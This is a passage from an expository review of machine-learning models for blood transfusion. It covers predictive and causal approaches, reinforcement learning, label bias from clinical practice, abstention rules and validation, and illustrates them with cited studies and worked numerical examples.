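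If a physician orders two units from the blood bank at 6:50, a model that runs at 7:00 with access to the order will predict the transfusion with near certainty, but the physician will learn nothing new. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish inputs of this kind from ordinary leakage because they are available in time but reflect a judgment that clinicians have already made. Their example is an early sepsis-prediction model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records. Its AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When evaluators also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The AUROC of an updated version fell by only about 0.02 in a similar test, so developers have to check each model separately.

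Whether such inputs are acceptable depends on the model's purpose. A blood bank planning its stock should use every order it has, but a physician who is still deciding whether to place an order needs a forecast that does not depend on that order. Other inputs can also reflect earlier decisions. For example, the type of treatment is one of nine inputs to the brain-injury model in *Development of an automated machine learning-based prediction model and interactive tool*.

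### Intensive care, gastrointestinal bleeding and trauma

Published models differ widely in their patients, inputs and labels.

| Model | Patients | Inputs | Label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory intensive care | 72,072 encounters, 25% with transfusion | 43 laboratory values and vital signs | Any blood product | 0.94–0.97 |
| Upper gastrointestinal bleeding | 849, 23% with transfusion | Age, sex, first vital signs and laboratory results, cause of bleeding | Transfusion, then its dose | 0.97 |
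| Prehospital trauma | 364,350 in the US, 54,210 elsewhere | Vital signs, injuries, how they happened, blood-thinning drugs | Any transfusion; red cells | About 0.87 outside the US |
| TRANSFUSE | 816,618 surgical patients, 2.3% with transfusion | 24 yes-or-no items known before surgery | One or more units of red cells during surgery | 0.90–0.93 |

Rafiei, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Meta-Model for Predicting the Need for Blood Transfusion*, predicted transfusion within 24 hours for all intensive-care patients without trauma at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. They discarded measurements missing more than 90% of the time and estimated other missing values from the patient's remaining data. A random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a support vector machine (which looks for a boundary between patients who were transfused and those who weren't) each made a prediction, and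 a fourth model combined the three. The team tested the models on each year from 2016 to 2020 after training on the other four. Combining models helped only a little, since plain logistic regression already reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94.

The high scores may be largely due to how the researchers chose the time windows. The inputs cover up to 24 hours before the transfusion began for patients who received blood, but the first 24 hours after admission for everyone else. Hemoglobin tends to fall during a stay in intensive care, partly because of blood sampling and intravenous fluids, so the model may have learned in part to tell later days from first days. A physician would want the model to be trained on cases like a patient who gets through day six with a hemoglobin of 8.2 g/dL and no transfusion, but the data include only that patient's first day.

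The data recorded in the period before a transfusion also include the results that prompted the order. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) warns that a model making predictions too close to the event detects what the staff already know.

The Emory label covers red cells, platelets, plasma and whole blood, so a physician who sees an output of 80% cannot tell which product to expect. Rafiei and colleagues found that some patients with hemoglobin well above 7 g/dL received transfusions while others below it did not, and concluded that hemoglobin alone is not enough for decision support. They may be right, but some of the patients with high hemoglobin probably received platelets or plasma, and others may have received red cells they did not need. Where the paper's title has "the Need for", another version has "the Likelihood of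 Receiving", which describes the label better.

The model for upper gastrointestinal bleeding uses more clinical knowledge. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Blood Transfusion Need and Dose*, had records from three hospitals in Chongqing, China, that included only 194 transfused patients. With so few, an ordinary gradient-boosting model could find by chance that the risk of transfusion drops as hemoglobin falls from 7.5 to 7.0. Li and colleagues ruled this out with monotonic constraints, so that higher hemoglobin or blood pressure can only lower the predicted probability and slower clotting can only raise it. They also let inputs interact only in pairs that proved important in at least four of five rounds of training, such as blood pressure with pulse. During training, they gave more weight to the groups of patients for whom the model did worst.

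The model was trained on data from two hospitals and tested on data from the third. At a threshold of 50%, it identified 99% of patients who received blood and wrongly flagged 13% of those who did not. Its inputs include the cause of the bleeding, which physicians usually confirm by endoscopy. A patient who is bleeding heavily may need blood before the endoscopy, and the model would then have to run without that input.

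A second stage estimates the dose by predicting a low and a high value for each patient. It then adjusts this range according to how often the doses of patients not used to fit the model fell outside their predicted ranges. The resulting 95% intervals contained the actual dose in 94% of transfused patients. But the actual dose is what the physician gave, so if physicians at these hospitals habitually gave two units when one would have been enough, an accurate interval would center on two.

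The data also don't show that all the transfusions were necessary. The first hemoglobin of transfused patients averaged 7.2 g/dL, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If the values followed a bell curve, about a third of these patients started above 8. Some had probably dropped further by the time they received blood, since hemoglobin takes time to fall after bleeding starts. Still, restrictive transfusion reduced deaths in this patient group in the pooled trials, so a model that copies liberal transfusion habits could be especially harmful here.

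The trauma model makes its prediction earlier, using what an ambulance crew knows before the patient reaches the hospital. Its developers trained it on a US trauma registry and tested it on patients from Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Ireland and Canada, according to the Insight Centre's *Patricia Maguire in Lancet Digital Health* (2026). AABB's *AI Model May Help Identify Trauma Patients Requiring Prehospital Transfusion* (2026) reports that the model predicted transfusion better than either the shock index (pulse divided by systolic blood pressure) or the first hemoglobin measured in the emergency department.

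Its AUROC is the lowest of the four, but its forecast may be the most useful, because the crew can warn the hospital before anyone there has seen the patient. Some evidence also suggests that it detects more than the habits of trauma teams. Patients with a high predicted probability more often needed early surgery to stop bleeding or died of blood loss, and neither outcome depends much on how readily a hospital transfuses. The investigators still caution that the transfusions in the registries reflect clinical judgment and local practice, and they do not consider the model ready for clinical use.

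### A score made of 24 yes-or-no items

A simple model can predict transfusion well. Eyth, Borngaesser and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Risk Model to Predict Intraoperative Blood Transfusion*, used logistic regression to build the TRANSFUSE score, which staff can add up by hand. Severe anemia adds the most points, 16 out of a possible 62. Three machine-learning models fitted to the same data predicted transfusion about as well as the score.

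In *Artificial Intelligence in Patient Blood Management*, Coelho, Silva and colleagues (2025) reviewed 338 studies and judged machine learning more favorably, finding that it generally did better than logistic regression and clinical scores. Some of that advantage may come from comparing it with weak alternatives. TRUST, an older score designed for heart surgery, had an AUROC of only 0.64 in the New York hospitals where Eyth and colleagues developed TRANSFUSE, while their own logistic regression reached 0.93. To justify a complex model, developers should compare it with a well-fitted simple one.

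Simple models depend on good data just as much. With 30 points as the cutoff for high risk, TRANSFUSE caught 87% of transfusions in the New York development data but only 60% in a Boston hospital. According to the published patient characteristics, 14% of the New York patients had moderate anemia and 8% had low albumin (a blood protein), while both figures were about 0.2% in Boston. The two groups are unlikely to differ that much, so the Boston records probably lacked many of the laboratory values. Patients there would then have scored fewer points than they should have, which may explain why the model missed more transfusions.

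### A perfect forecast of imperfect practice

In a hypothetical hospital, physicians transfuse 60 of 100 patients, but only 25 of the 60 need blood. A model that reproduces these decisions exactly gives all 60 a higher probability of transfusion than the other 40, so its AUROC is 1. If the hospital turns the model's predictions into recommendations, 35 of the 60 recommendations to transfuse will be for patients who don't need it.

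A better adviser would get a worse score. Here is the same model beside one that recommends blood only for the 25 patients who need it:

| Model | Recommended transfusions | Unneeded | AUROC for recorded transfusion | AUROC for need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces practice | 60 | 35 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Identifies need | 25 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Developers who pick the model with the higher AUROC for recorded transfusion will pick the wrong one. They cannot calculate the table's last column from hospital records.

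The model copies underuse too. If 5 of the 40 patients without a transfusion had needed one, it would recommend against transfusing patients like them. A trauma patient who urgently needs blood but bleeds to death before any arrives also counts as "not transfused".

Valério, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the prediction of intraoperative red blood cell transfusion*, pooled five studies of heart surgery in which the share of patients who received red cells ranged from 14% to 57%. Both the operations and the transfusion practices differed between studies, and the reviewers concluded that the models predict local practice rather than physiological need. In one study, the surgeon's name was the third most important predictor, after hematocrit and age. Some surgeons' patients may bleed more, or some surgeons may order blood sooner. A model can use the name to predict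 transfusion without distinguishing between these explanations, but a physician who wants advice on whether to transfuse needs to know which one applies.

Because a model averages over many physicians, it filters out individual quirks, but it also spreads the majority's mistakes. Suppose 2 of 10 physicians would transfuse a certain kind of patient at 8.5 g/dL. The model estimates a probability of 20% and, with a threshold of 50%, advises all ten against transfusion, which corrects the two if the other eight are right. But if 8 of the 10 would transfuse, the model estimates 80% and recommends blood for every such patient, including those of the two physicians who would have waited, even if those two are right. If physicians follow the advice, their orders also become labels for the next version of the model, and the majority's habit will look even more common.

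### Forecasts for the blood bank

These forecasts are still useful for planning a blood bank's work. The bank has to supply what physicians order, whether or not the orders are justified, so here the recorded transfusion is the right label and the surgeon's name is a good input. Coelho and colleagues cite a model, tested on more than four million operations, that reduced unnecessary type-and-screen orders by a third. S-PATH serves the same purpose. At Montefiore Medical Center in New York, surgical teams already use the TRANSFUSE score to decide how many units to crossmatch before a liver transplant.

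These forecasts go out of date. If a hospital reduces unnecessary transfusions, a model fitted to earlier years will overestimate blood use until developers retrain it.

A forecast meant for preparing blood can also easily become a recommendation to transfuse it. Li and colleagues discuss a threshold of 20% for closer monitoring or crossmatching, and describe their outputs as support for the physician rather than definitive recommendations. Yet they call the prototype a "transfusion recommendation system", and for one example patient it displays a probability of 89% and a recommended dose of 400 mL of red cells. A physician could reasonably take that screen as advice to transfuse. The same forecast would be much less likely to mislead anyone if it were sent to the blood bank as a request to have 400 mL ready.

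### Correcting the labels

To build a model that advises on transfusion, developers could try training it on experts' judgments of whether each patient needed blood, rather than on records of what physicians did. At 10 minutes a chart, reviewing the 18,314 transfused encounters at Emory would take the experts about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. To find patients who should have received blood but did not, they would have to review all 72,072 encounters, which would take about 12,000 hours.

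Reviewing only a sample of patients takes less work but gives the model few mistakes to learn from. If a quarter of 1,000 patients received blood and a fifth of those transfusions were unjustified, the sample would include 50 examples of overuse. The audits of overuse also show that experts disagree about when a patient needs blood, so the model would learn the reviewers' standard, strict or lax, instead of the hospital's.

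Chart review helps only if the reviewers judge whether each patient needed a transfusion. In the study by Glance and colleagues, a physician checked all 1,734 records, but mainly to correct the reasons given for cesarean sections, and the label was still whether the mother had received blood. Glance and colleagues suggest that language models could extract accurate information from clinical notes. That might save most of the review time, but someone would still have to define what counts as needing a transfusion.

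A guideline can supply that definition. *Predicting Red Blood Cell Transfusion After Cesarean Delivery Using Machine Learning* (Gabbai, Gilboa and colleagues, 2026) defined transfusion after a cesarean by severe hemorrhage, a hemoglobin below 7 g/dL, or symptoms of anemia with a hemoglobin of 7 to 8 g/dL. A computer can apply most of such a definition to thousands of records in minutes, but it can check for symptoms only if someone recorded them.

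Developers who use a guideline must decide what to do with transfusions that fall outside it. If they drop these cases, the training data will lack many of the borderline patients for whom physicians most want advice. If they relabel them as "not transfused", they mark justified exceptions as mistakes, and the NHS audit found many such exceptions. Under either approach, patients who should have received blood but did not are still labeled "not transfused" unless developers relabel them as well.

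A label based on a guideline can also make the model redundant. If the label is mostly "hemoglobin below 7 g/dL" and the current hemoglobin is one of the inputs, the model will mostly reproduce a cutoff that a simple alert could apply. The model is more useful when it predicts early who will later meet the criteria, as Gabbai and colleagues intended. When the guideline changes, the labels become wrong. A model trained on AABB's 2023 thresholds would learn to treat a transfusion at a hemoglobin of 8.8 g/dL after a heart attack as overuse, but AABB recommended such transfusions two years later.

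## Models that estimate who benefits from transfusion

We can observe a patient's outcome with a transfusion or without one, but not both, so a model that estimates the benefit must infer the other outcome from similar patients who received the opposite treatment. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this for red cells, mostly with intensive-care records, and have reached different conclusions about which patients benefit.

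### The treatment effect and its assumptions

Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, define the treatment effect for a patient with features x as:

τ(x) = E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x]

Y¹ is the outcome with transfusion, Y⁰ is the outcome without it, and E is the average over all patients with those features. If 85% of patients like this one would be alive after 90 days with a transfusion and 82% without, the effect on survival is 3 percentage points.

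Estimating τ(x) from records requires no unmeasured confounding, which means that among patients with the same recorded features, the decision to transfuse must not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. No test of the data can confirm this, and a larger database doesn't make it more likely to be true.

The records must also contain comparable patients whom physicians treated both with and without transfusion, a condition called overlap. If a hospital transfuses everyone with hemoglobin below 6 g/dL, its records can't show what happens when physicians withhold blood at that level. Analysts check for overlap with the propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with features x receives the treatment. A model that predicts who will be transfused is a propensity model. Its developers aim for a high AUROC, but a high AUROC indicates poor overlap, and a value close to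 1 means that physicians treated nearly all similar patients the same way.

Estimating who benefits also requires assuming that "transfusion" means roughly the same thing for every patient, which is doubtful if some received one unit and others four. It also requires assuming that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, though it might during a blood shortage.

Gutman and colleagues advise developers to pick a single decision made at a well-defined time, with few options and no clear guideline, because physicians facing such a decision tend to treat similar patients differently. Red-cell transfusion for a stable patient with hemoglobin between 7 and 9 g/dL fits this description fairly well.

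### Confounding by indication

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with anemia, 200 of them severely ill, and transfusion has no effect on anyone's survival.

| Patients | Transfused | Deaths | Not transfused | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill (200) | 160 | 64 (40%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Others (800) | 160 | 16 (10%) | 640 | 64 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 320 | 80 (25%) | 680 | 80 (11.8%) |

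Overall, transfused patients die about twice as often as untransfused patients. Half of the transfused patients were severely ill, compared with 6% of the untransfused. An analyst who compares patients within each severity group finds the correct effect of zero, but only if the records show who was severely ill.

In real records, adjustment usually narrows the mortality gap between transfused and untransfused patients but does not close it. In *Anemia and blood transfusion in critically ill patients*, mortality was 29.0% among patients who received blood and 14.9% among those who did not. After propensity-score matching, 28-day mortality was 22.7% with transfusion and 17.1% without. The remaining gap could be due to harm from transfusion or to differences in severity that the matching missed, and these data are not enough to separate the two.

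Bosch, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Red Blood Cell Transfusion at a Hemoglobin Threshold of Seven g/dL*, used a different approach, regression discontinuity. Patients at 6.9 and 7.1 g/dL are almost equally ill, but physicians who follow the usual threshold are more likely to transfuse at 6.9. If transfusion helps, outcomes should improve abruptly just below 7.0. In three large sets of hospital data, organ function showed no such improvement. This result is valuable because patients in both arms of the main threshold trials received blood once their hemoglobin fell below 7. But it is an average for patients close to one hemoglobin value and doesn't help a physician tell which of them would benefit.

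### A causal forest for patients with sepsis

Each decision tree in a causal forest splits patients into groups, such as those above and below age 70. It chooses splits that make the difference in outcome between treated and untreated patients vary as much as possible between the two groups. Suppose one of the final groups contains 20 transfused patients, of whom 15 survived, and 25 untransfused patients, of whom 15 survived. For a new patient who falls into that group, the tree estimates that transfusion would raise the chance of survival by 75% − 60% = 15 percentage points.

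With so few patients, much of that estimate is due to chance. The forest therefore averages thousands of trees, each grown on a random sample. It also uses "honest" splitting, in which half of a tree's patients determine the splits and the other half supply the estimates. If the same patients did both, chance differences that shaped the splits would also appear in the estimates as treatment effects.

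The sepsis study by Yang and colleagues used 5,000 such trees. The researchers matched 826 transfused patients from the MIMIC-IV database with 826 untransfused ones on 48 characteristics, and found no significant difference in 90-day survival between the two groups. The forest then estimated individual effects from ten measurements taken on the first day in intensive care, including a severity score, age, heart rate and white cell count. Hemoglobin was not among them. Yang and colleagues validated the forest on 868 matched patients from an older database, MIMIC-III, and divided each set of patients into quarters by estimated effect:

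| Quarter | Effect on survival, MIMIC-IV (percentage points) | Effect on survival, MIMIC-III (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.1 | −5.4 |
| Second | +1.0 | −2.1 |
| Third | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Highest | +8.3 | +3.6 |

In both databases, transfused patients in the highest quarter survived longer than untransfused ones, and those in the lowest quarter died sooner. A calibration test also supported the forest, with a coefficient of 1.64 and a standard error of 0.48. The coefficient is 1 if predicted differences between patients match the observed ones and 0 if they are uninformative.

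This is some evidence that the forest detected a real pattern in the records, but it does not show that transfusion caused it. Matching made the two groups similar overall, but not within each quarter. If physicians withheld blood from some of the sickest patients because they expected those patients to die, transfusion would look most beneficial among the very ill, which is where the forest estimated the largest benefit.

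The choice of patients could also have made transfusion look better than it is. Yang and colleagues excluded anyone who received more than 670 mL of red cells, roughly two units, in the first five days. A transfused patient who began to bleed on the third day and needed four more units would be excluded, while an untransfused patient who deteriorated and died would stay in the study. A patient who died on the second day, before anyone ordered blood, would count as untransfused. A physician on the first day also cannot know which patients will need more than two units.

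The validation is also weaker than it appears because both databases come from the same Boston hospital and their years overlap from 2008 to 2012, so some patients may be in both. Even so, the results differ between the databases. If physicians transfused everyone with a positive estimate, they would give blood to about three quarters of the MIMIC-IV patients but well under half of the MIMIC-III patients.

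The results for age are also puzzling. The quarter of patients with the largest benefit was the oldest, but when the forest's other inputs were held constant, the benefit decreased with age. TRISS, a randomized trial in septic shock, offers a partial check. *Heterogenous treatment effects of transfusion thresholds by patient age* reanalyzed 998 of its patients and found no sign that the effect of transfusing at 9 rather than 7 g/dL depended on age.

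### Other estimates from intensive-care records

Kranenburg, Arbous and colleagues (2022) defined the moment of decision more carefully in *Predicting organ functioning with and without blood transfusion in critically ill patients*. They took 28,702 hemoglobin results between 6 and 9 g/dL from non-bleeding patients at a Dutch hospital and checked whether a transfusion followed within six hours, which happened in 22% of cases. The outcome was the next day's SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24 (worst).

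Patients scored 0.29 points higher after a transfusion than without one. After adjustment for severity and other confounders, the difference fell to 0.08 points (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.18). Earlier studies linked changes of 1 or 2 points to mortality, so an average effect of this size is negligible.

Kranenburg and colleagues then fitted a regression in which the effect of transfusion could vary with every patient characteristic. Its predictions for individual decisions ranged from an improvement of 2.2 points to a worsening of 2.4. A model with so many adjustable terms will produce varied predictions from noise alone, so this spread does not prove that transfusion helps some patients and harms others. They did not test the model at another hospital, and they concluded that no such analysis "can answer individual clinical care questions definitively".

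The Dutch and Boston studies also had different results for very ill patients. In Boston, the forest estimated more benefit for patients with higher severity scores and lower bicarbonate, a sign of acid building up in the blood. In the Netherlands, transfusion was followed by worse organ function in patients on ventilators and in those with high lactate, who might be expected to need oxygen most. The studies measured different outcomes, and few of the Dutch patients were admitted for sepsis, so they could both be right. But uncorrected confounding could also explain either result, and hospitals that adopted different models would get different advice for some of their sickest patients.

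Kranenburg and colleagues chose a next-day outcome partly because an untransfused patient may receive blood a day later, which makes the comparison less clear. AABB's *New Dynamic Prediction Model Could Help Guide Platelet Transfusions in Preterm Infants* (2025) describes a model that addresses this problem by specifying how long platelets are withheld. It estimates an infant's risk of major bleeding or death if physicians transfuse within six hours and if they withhold platelets for three days. A physician can see what each estimate means, but small errors in the two risks can add up to a large error in the difference. If both true risks are 12% and the model estimates 10% and 14%, the estimated effect will be 4 percentage points when the true effect is zero.

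Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of post-transfusion hemoglobin levels on survival in critically Ill patients*, asked how high hemoglobin should be after a transfusion. They studied 3,710 intensive-care admissions with hemoglobin no higher than about 8 g/dL before transfusion, and tested the model on 4,719 admissions to other US hospitals. Their method, double machine learning, uses a patient's other characteristics to predict both the hemoglobin the patient reaches and the risk of death. It then examines whether patients who reached a higher hemoglobin than predicted also died less often than predicted. Estimated mortality was lowest at a post-transfusion hemoglobin of about 11 g/dL in both sets of patients.

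This evidence does not justify aiming for 11 g/dL. Reaching that level from the average starting point of 6.8 would take about four units, and the liberal strategy in TRICC, which had almost exactly the same target, did not improve survival. Kang and colleagues reply that their patients, unlike those in the trial, had a single early episode of transfusion. But they also identify a serious problem with their method, because hemoglobin after a transfusion partly reflects the patient's condition. If a patient keeps bleeding, their hemoglobin stays low despite several units and they are more likely to die, so a high value may be a sign of recovery rather than its cause.

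Few patients had hemoglobin levels near 11 g/dL, either. The average after transfusion was 9.0, with a standard deviation of 1.3, so only about 6% would have reached 11 if the values followed a bell curve. In the validation data, patients who died had a slightly higher average (9.2) than survivors (8.9), so the apparent advantage of 11 in that data depends heavily on the model's adjustments.

### Individual effects from randomized trials

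Randomized trials avoid the two main problems with hospital records. They assign treatment at random, so the severity of a patient's illness cannot influence it, and every kind of patient in the trial has a known probability of receiving either strategy. Researchers can run causal forests on trial data too. In *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data*, Van Vogt, Gordon and colleagues (2025) did this for two drugs used in septic shock.

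The closest equivalent for red cells is *Individualized transfusion decisions to minimize adverse cardiovascular outcomes* (Portela, Ducrocq and colleagues, 2025), which applied machine learning to data from 3,447 of the participants in MINT, the trial of patients with a heart attack and anemia. The researchers found no patient characteristics that changed the effect of liberal transfusion on death, or on death and heart attack combined. They concluded that the average result, which favored liberal transfusion, may be the best guide for all such patients.

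For a broader outcome that also counted strokes and unplanned procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, they did derive an algorithm that uses 12 patient characteristics. They estimated that 15.2% of patients would have one of these events within 30 days if each received the strategy the algorithm favored, compared with 17.5% if everyone received the liberal strategy and 19.2% if everyone received the restrictive one.

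A 2.3-point reduction compared with the liberal strategy would be worthwhile if it were replicated in other patients. But the researchers found no individual differences for death or heart attack, so the gain probably comes mostly from strokes and procedures, which are less serious on average than death. The gain could also be due to chance, since the researchers examined three outcomes. Portela and colleagues say the algorithm needs testing on other patients before anyone uses it.

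Trial data lose some of their advantage when analysts use them to compare treatments that the trial did not randomly assign. *Effect of four hemoglobin transfusion threshold strategies* used data from MINT to estimate outcomes at thresholds of 7, 8, 9 and 10 g/dL. The MINT investigators had not assigned anyone to a threshold of 9, so that estimate depends on statistical adjustment, much as it would with hospital records.

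### Reinforcement learning

A patient in intensive care may face a transfusion decision several times a day, and each decision affects the next. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for choosing a sequence of actions that leads to the best total result. Wang, Zhao and Petzold (2022), in *Predicting the Need for Blood Transfusion in Intensive Care Units with Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to 15,418 patients in MIMIC-III and 2,190 trauma patients in San Francisco. They divided each stay into four-hour windows and defined:

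- **State:** a summary of the patient's history up to that window, which a neural network computes from vital signs, laboratory results, demographics and earlier transfusions.
- **Action:** to give red cells in that window or not.
- **Reward:** +10 at the end if the patient survived for 28 days and −10 if not. One version added +1 whenever the SOFA score improved and −1 whenever it worsened.

The algorithm learns a value Q for each action in each state, which is the total reward to expect if the physician takes that action now and the best available actions afterward. It repeatedly moves each value toward a target:

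target for Q(state, action) = reward + γ × highest Q in the next state

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 for survival 30 windows from now counts as 10 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 7.4. Because each target uses the value of the next state, information about survival spreads backward from the end of a stay to the first decisions. If the final values for a patient are 6.1 for transfusing and 6.4 for waiting, the model recommends waiting.

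Taking the highest value in the formula creates a problem when the data come only from past records. If no physician ever withheld blood in a certain state, the network has to estimate the value of doing so without data. When an estimate is too high, the algorithm selects it because it is high and carries the error into the values of earlier states. A robot or a game-playing program can correct the error by trying the action, but experimenting on patients this way would be unethical.

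Batch-constrained Q-learning avoids the problem by considering only actions that physicians took reasonably often. A second network estimates how likely physicians were to take each action, and the algorithm drops any action whose probability, divided by that of the most likely action, falls below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.3, if physicians transfused in 70% of similar cases, the ratio for waiting is 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43 and the model may recommend waiting. If they transfused in 90%, the ratio is 0.11 and transfusion is the only option left. The constraint makes the model safer but prevents it from correcting a habit that nearly all physicians share.

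On MIMIC-III, the best version agreed with physicians' red-cell decisions 85% of the time, as did an ordinary gradient-boosting model trained to predict those decisions. Wang and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of quality because they assume physicians generally decide well. But a model that always agreed with physicians would change nothing, so any benefit must come from the 15% of decisions where the two differ, and the agreement rate doesn't indicate who was right in those cases.

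The researchers estimated the benefit with a simulation in which 28-day mortality among the San Francisco patients fell from 16.48% to 13.74%. However, they simulated new decisions only for patients who had received blood and died, and compared them with similar MIMIC-III patients who had survived. No survivor could die under the new policy, so the simulation could not count any deaths the policy might cause.

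Confounding affects this method as well. Wang and colleagues report that transfusion was correlated with better outcomes in MIMIC-III, which they interpret as evidence that transfusion helps. They also report that red cell transfusion was correlated with lower survival in San Francisco. A simpler explanation for the lower survival is that the trauma patients who bled most received the most blood.

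*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found a similar bias in a model that recommends fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Because healthier patients receive less treatment and do better, the algorithm learns to recommend too little. In one comparison, a policy of giving none of these drugs and almost no fluid scored about as well as physicians' actual treatment, which is hard to believe for septic shock. Liu and colleagues reduced the bias by grouping patients to better separate those in shock from the rest. Their model still rated 70% of physicians' actions as suboptimal with 99% confidence. That confidence accounts for the limited number of patients but not for information missing from their records.

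### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have fared under a new policy, using records of patients whom physicians treated under the old one. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy:

weight of a stay = product over its decisions of (probability of the action under the new policy ÷ probability under the physicians' policy)

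estimated value = sum of (weight × outcome) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose the new policy at the hospital with 1,000 anemic patients is never to transfuse. Transfused patients get a weight of zero. Physicians left 20% of the severely ill untransfused, so each of those 40 patients gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Each of the 640 other untransfused patients gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Of these two groups, 16 and 64 patients died, so the weighted deaths are 16 × 5 + 64 × 1.25 = 160 out of 1,000. The estimate of 16% is correct, because 160 patients died under the old policy and transfusion has no effect.

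If the records do not show severity, every untransfused patient gets the same weight, and the estimated death rate under a ban on transfusion is 11.8%. The ban would then falsely appear to prevent 42 deaths per 1,000 patients. Even data from a million patients would not correct this error.

Long stays are also hard to evaluate, because a stay counts fully only if the physicians' actions matched the new policy throughout. Wang and colleagues included stays of one to seven days, or 6 to 42 windows. If a policy agrees with physicians on 85% of decisions and the disagreements fall at random, about 38% of one-day stays match in every window, but only about 1 in 900 seven-day stays do, so the estimate for the longest stays would depend on a handful of patients.

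Other methods predict the outcome of each action with a model, or combine such predictions with weighting. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) recommends that researchers report several estimates and how many patients effectively contribute to them, and compare the policy with simple clinical rules. If the methods agree, random error is less of a concern, but they can all be wrong if the records omit something that influenced treatment. Zhao regards a good retrospective score as a reason to test the policy further, not as evidence that it improves care.

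### When the model should abstain

A model that recommends transfusion whenever its estimate is above zero will give advice for every patient, including those about whom it has learned almost nothing. Gutman and colleagues propose that it recommend a treatment only when the evidence is strong enough, and otherwise leave the decision to the physician. With illustrative limits of 5% and 95% on the propensity score, the rule is:

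```
for a patient with features x:
    p = probability that physicians would transfuse
    low, high = lower and upper limits of the effect on survival
    if p < 5% or p > 95%:  abstain
    else if low > 0:       recommend transfusion
    else if high < 0:      recommend against transfusion
    else:                  abstain
```

The next table applies the rule to four invented patients.

| Patient | Probability of transfusion in current practice | Effect on survival in percentage points (interval) | Output |
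|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | +6 (+2 to +10) | Transfuse |
| B | 40% | +3 (−4 to +10) | Abstain |
| C | 30% | −5 (−9 to −1) | Do not transfuse |
| D | 98% | +8 (+3 to +13) | Abstain |

Patient D's estimate may be less reliable than it looks, because it rests on the 2% of similar patients who did not receive blood, and they may have been unusual. Gutman and colleagues add that physicians rarely need advice about a patient whom nearly all of them would treat the same way. That is reasonable if the common practice is right. But if a hospital transfuses 98% of its hip patients at 7.8 g/dL out of habit, the model will abstain where advice could prevent the most overuse, and that advice will have to come from a trial or a guideline.

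A model that accounted for its uncertainty would often make no recommendation. Suppose transfusion reduces mortality from 10% to 8% in some group of patients. The data would need to include about 1,600 transfused and 1,600 untransfused patients from that group for a 95% interval around the difference to exclude zero. Yang and colleagues had 826 of each in their entire MIMIC-IV sample.

Abstention protects against random error, but it protects against confounding only if the interval accounts for confounding. In the hospital with 1,000 patients, a model without data on severity would estimate that transfusion raises mortality by 13 percentage points, with an interval of about 8 to 19. The rule would then recommend against transfusion instead of abstaining, even though transfusion has no effect in this example. More data would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

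Gutman and colleagues therefore recommend widening the interval with a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the effect assuming that some hidden factor influenced both treatment and outcome. The analyst has to choose how strong that factor might be. In the example, severe illness multiplies the odds of transfusion by 16, so an analyst who allows only for weak hidden factors could still get the wrong answer.

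Zero is also a debatable cutoff. With enough data, a model could show that a unit of blood improves survival by 0.1 percentage points, which may not justify the cost or the use of a scarce donation. A hospital could require the lower limit to exceed some minimum benefit before the model recommends transfusion. The model would then abstain more often, unless the hospital also let it advise against transfusions whose benefit is clearly below the minimum.

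The model should probably abstain for the 72-year-old woman with the new hip. The studies of individual effects in red-cell transfusion cover intensive care and heart attacks. Physicians at her hospital transfuse about 80% of patients like her, so its records include some who went without blood, but the hospital alone is unlikely to have the thousands of similar patients needed to detect a small benefit or harm.

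## How transfusion models are validated

Developers test a clinical model in stages, each of which can expose faults that the earlier ones miss. They usually start with records they kept out of training, then check whether the model's probabilities are accurate and whether it is useful at a chosen cutoff. If the results are good, they try the model at other hospitals, run it alongside usual care without showing clinicians its output, and test it in a randomized trial. After launch, the hospital has to keep checking it.

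S-PATH, which estimates the risk of red-cell transfusion during surgery, has reached a randomized trial. Recorded transfusions are a fair standard for testing it because it advises on whether to order a type and screen before the operation, not on whether to transfuse.

### Records the model has not seen

A flexible model can memorize chance patterns in its training data, such as a cluster of gallbladder operations with unusually heavy bleeding. Testing it on records it was not trained on reveals this, because the patterns do not recur there. S-PATH's developers trained it on about three million operations from the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program, an American registry, and tested it on operations from 2019 that they had kept out of training.

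Transfusion models are usually scored by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who received blood than to one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *External validation of a publicly available machine learning model* (Lou, 2023) reports an AUROC of 0.924 for S-PATH on the 2019 records, compared with 0.888 for the standard procedure list, which uses only how often each operation has led to transfusion. If 50 of 1,000 patients received red cells, there would be 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one transfused and one untransfused patient, and a model with S-PATH's AUROC would rank about 43,900 of them correctly.

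A list that uses no information about the patient can score this high because many of the pairs are easy to rank. Most operations almost never require blood, and any method can rank a liver transplant above a cataract removal. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict which of two patients having the same hip replacement is more likely to need blood.

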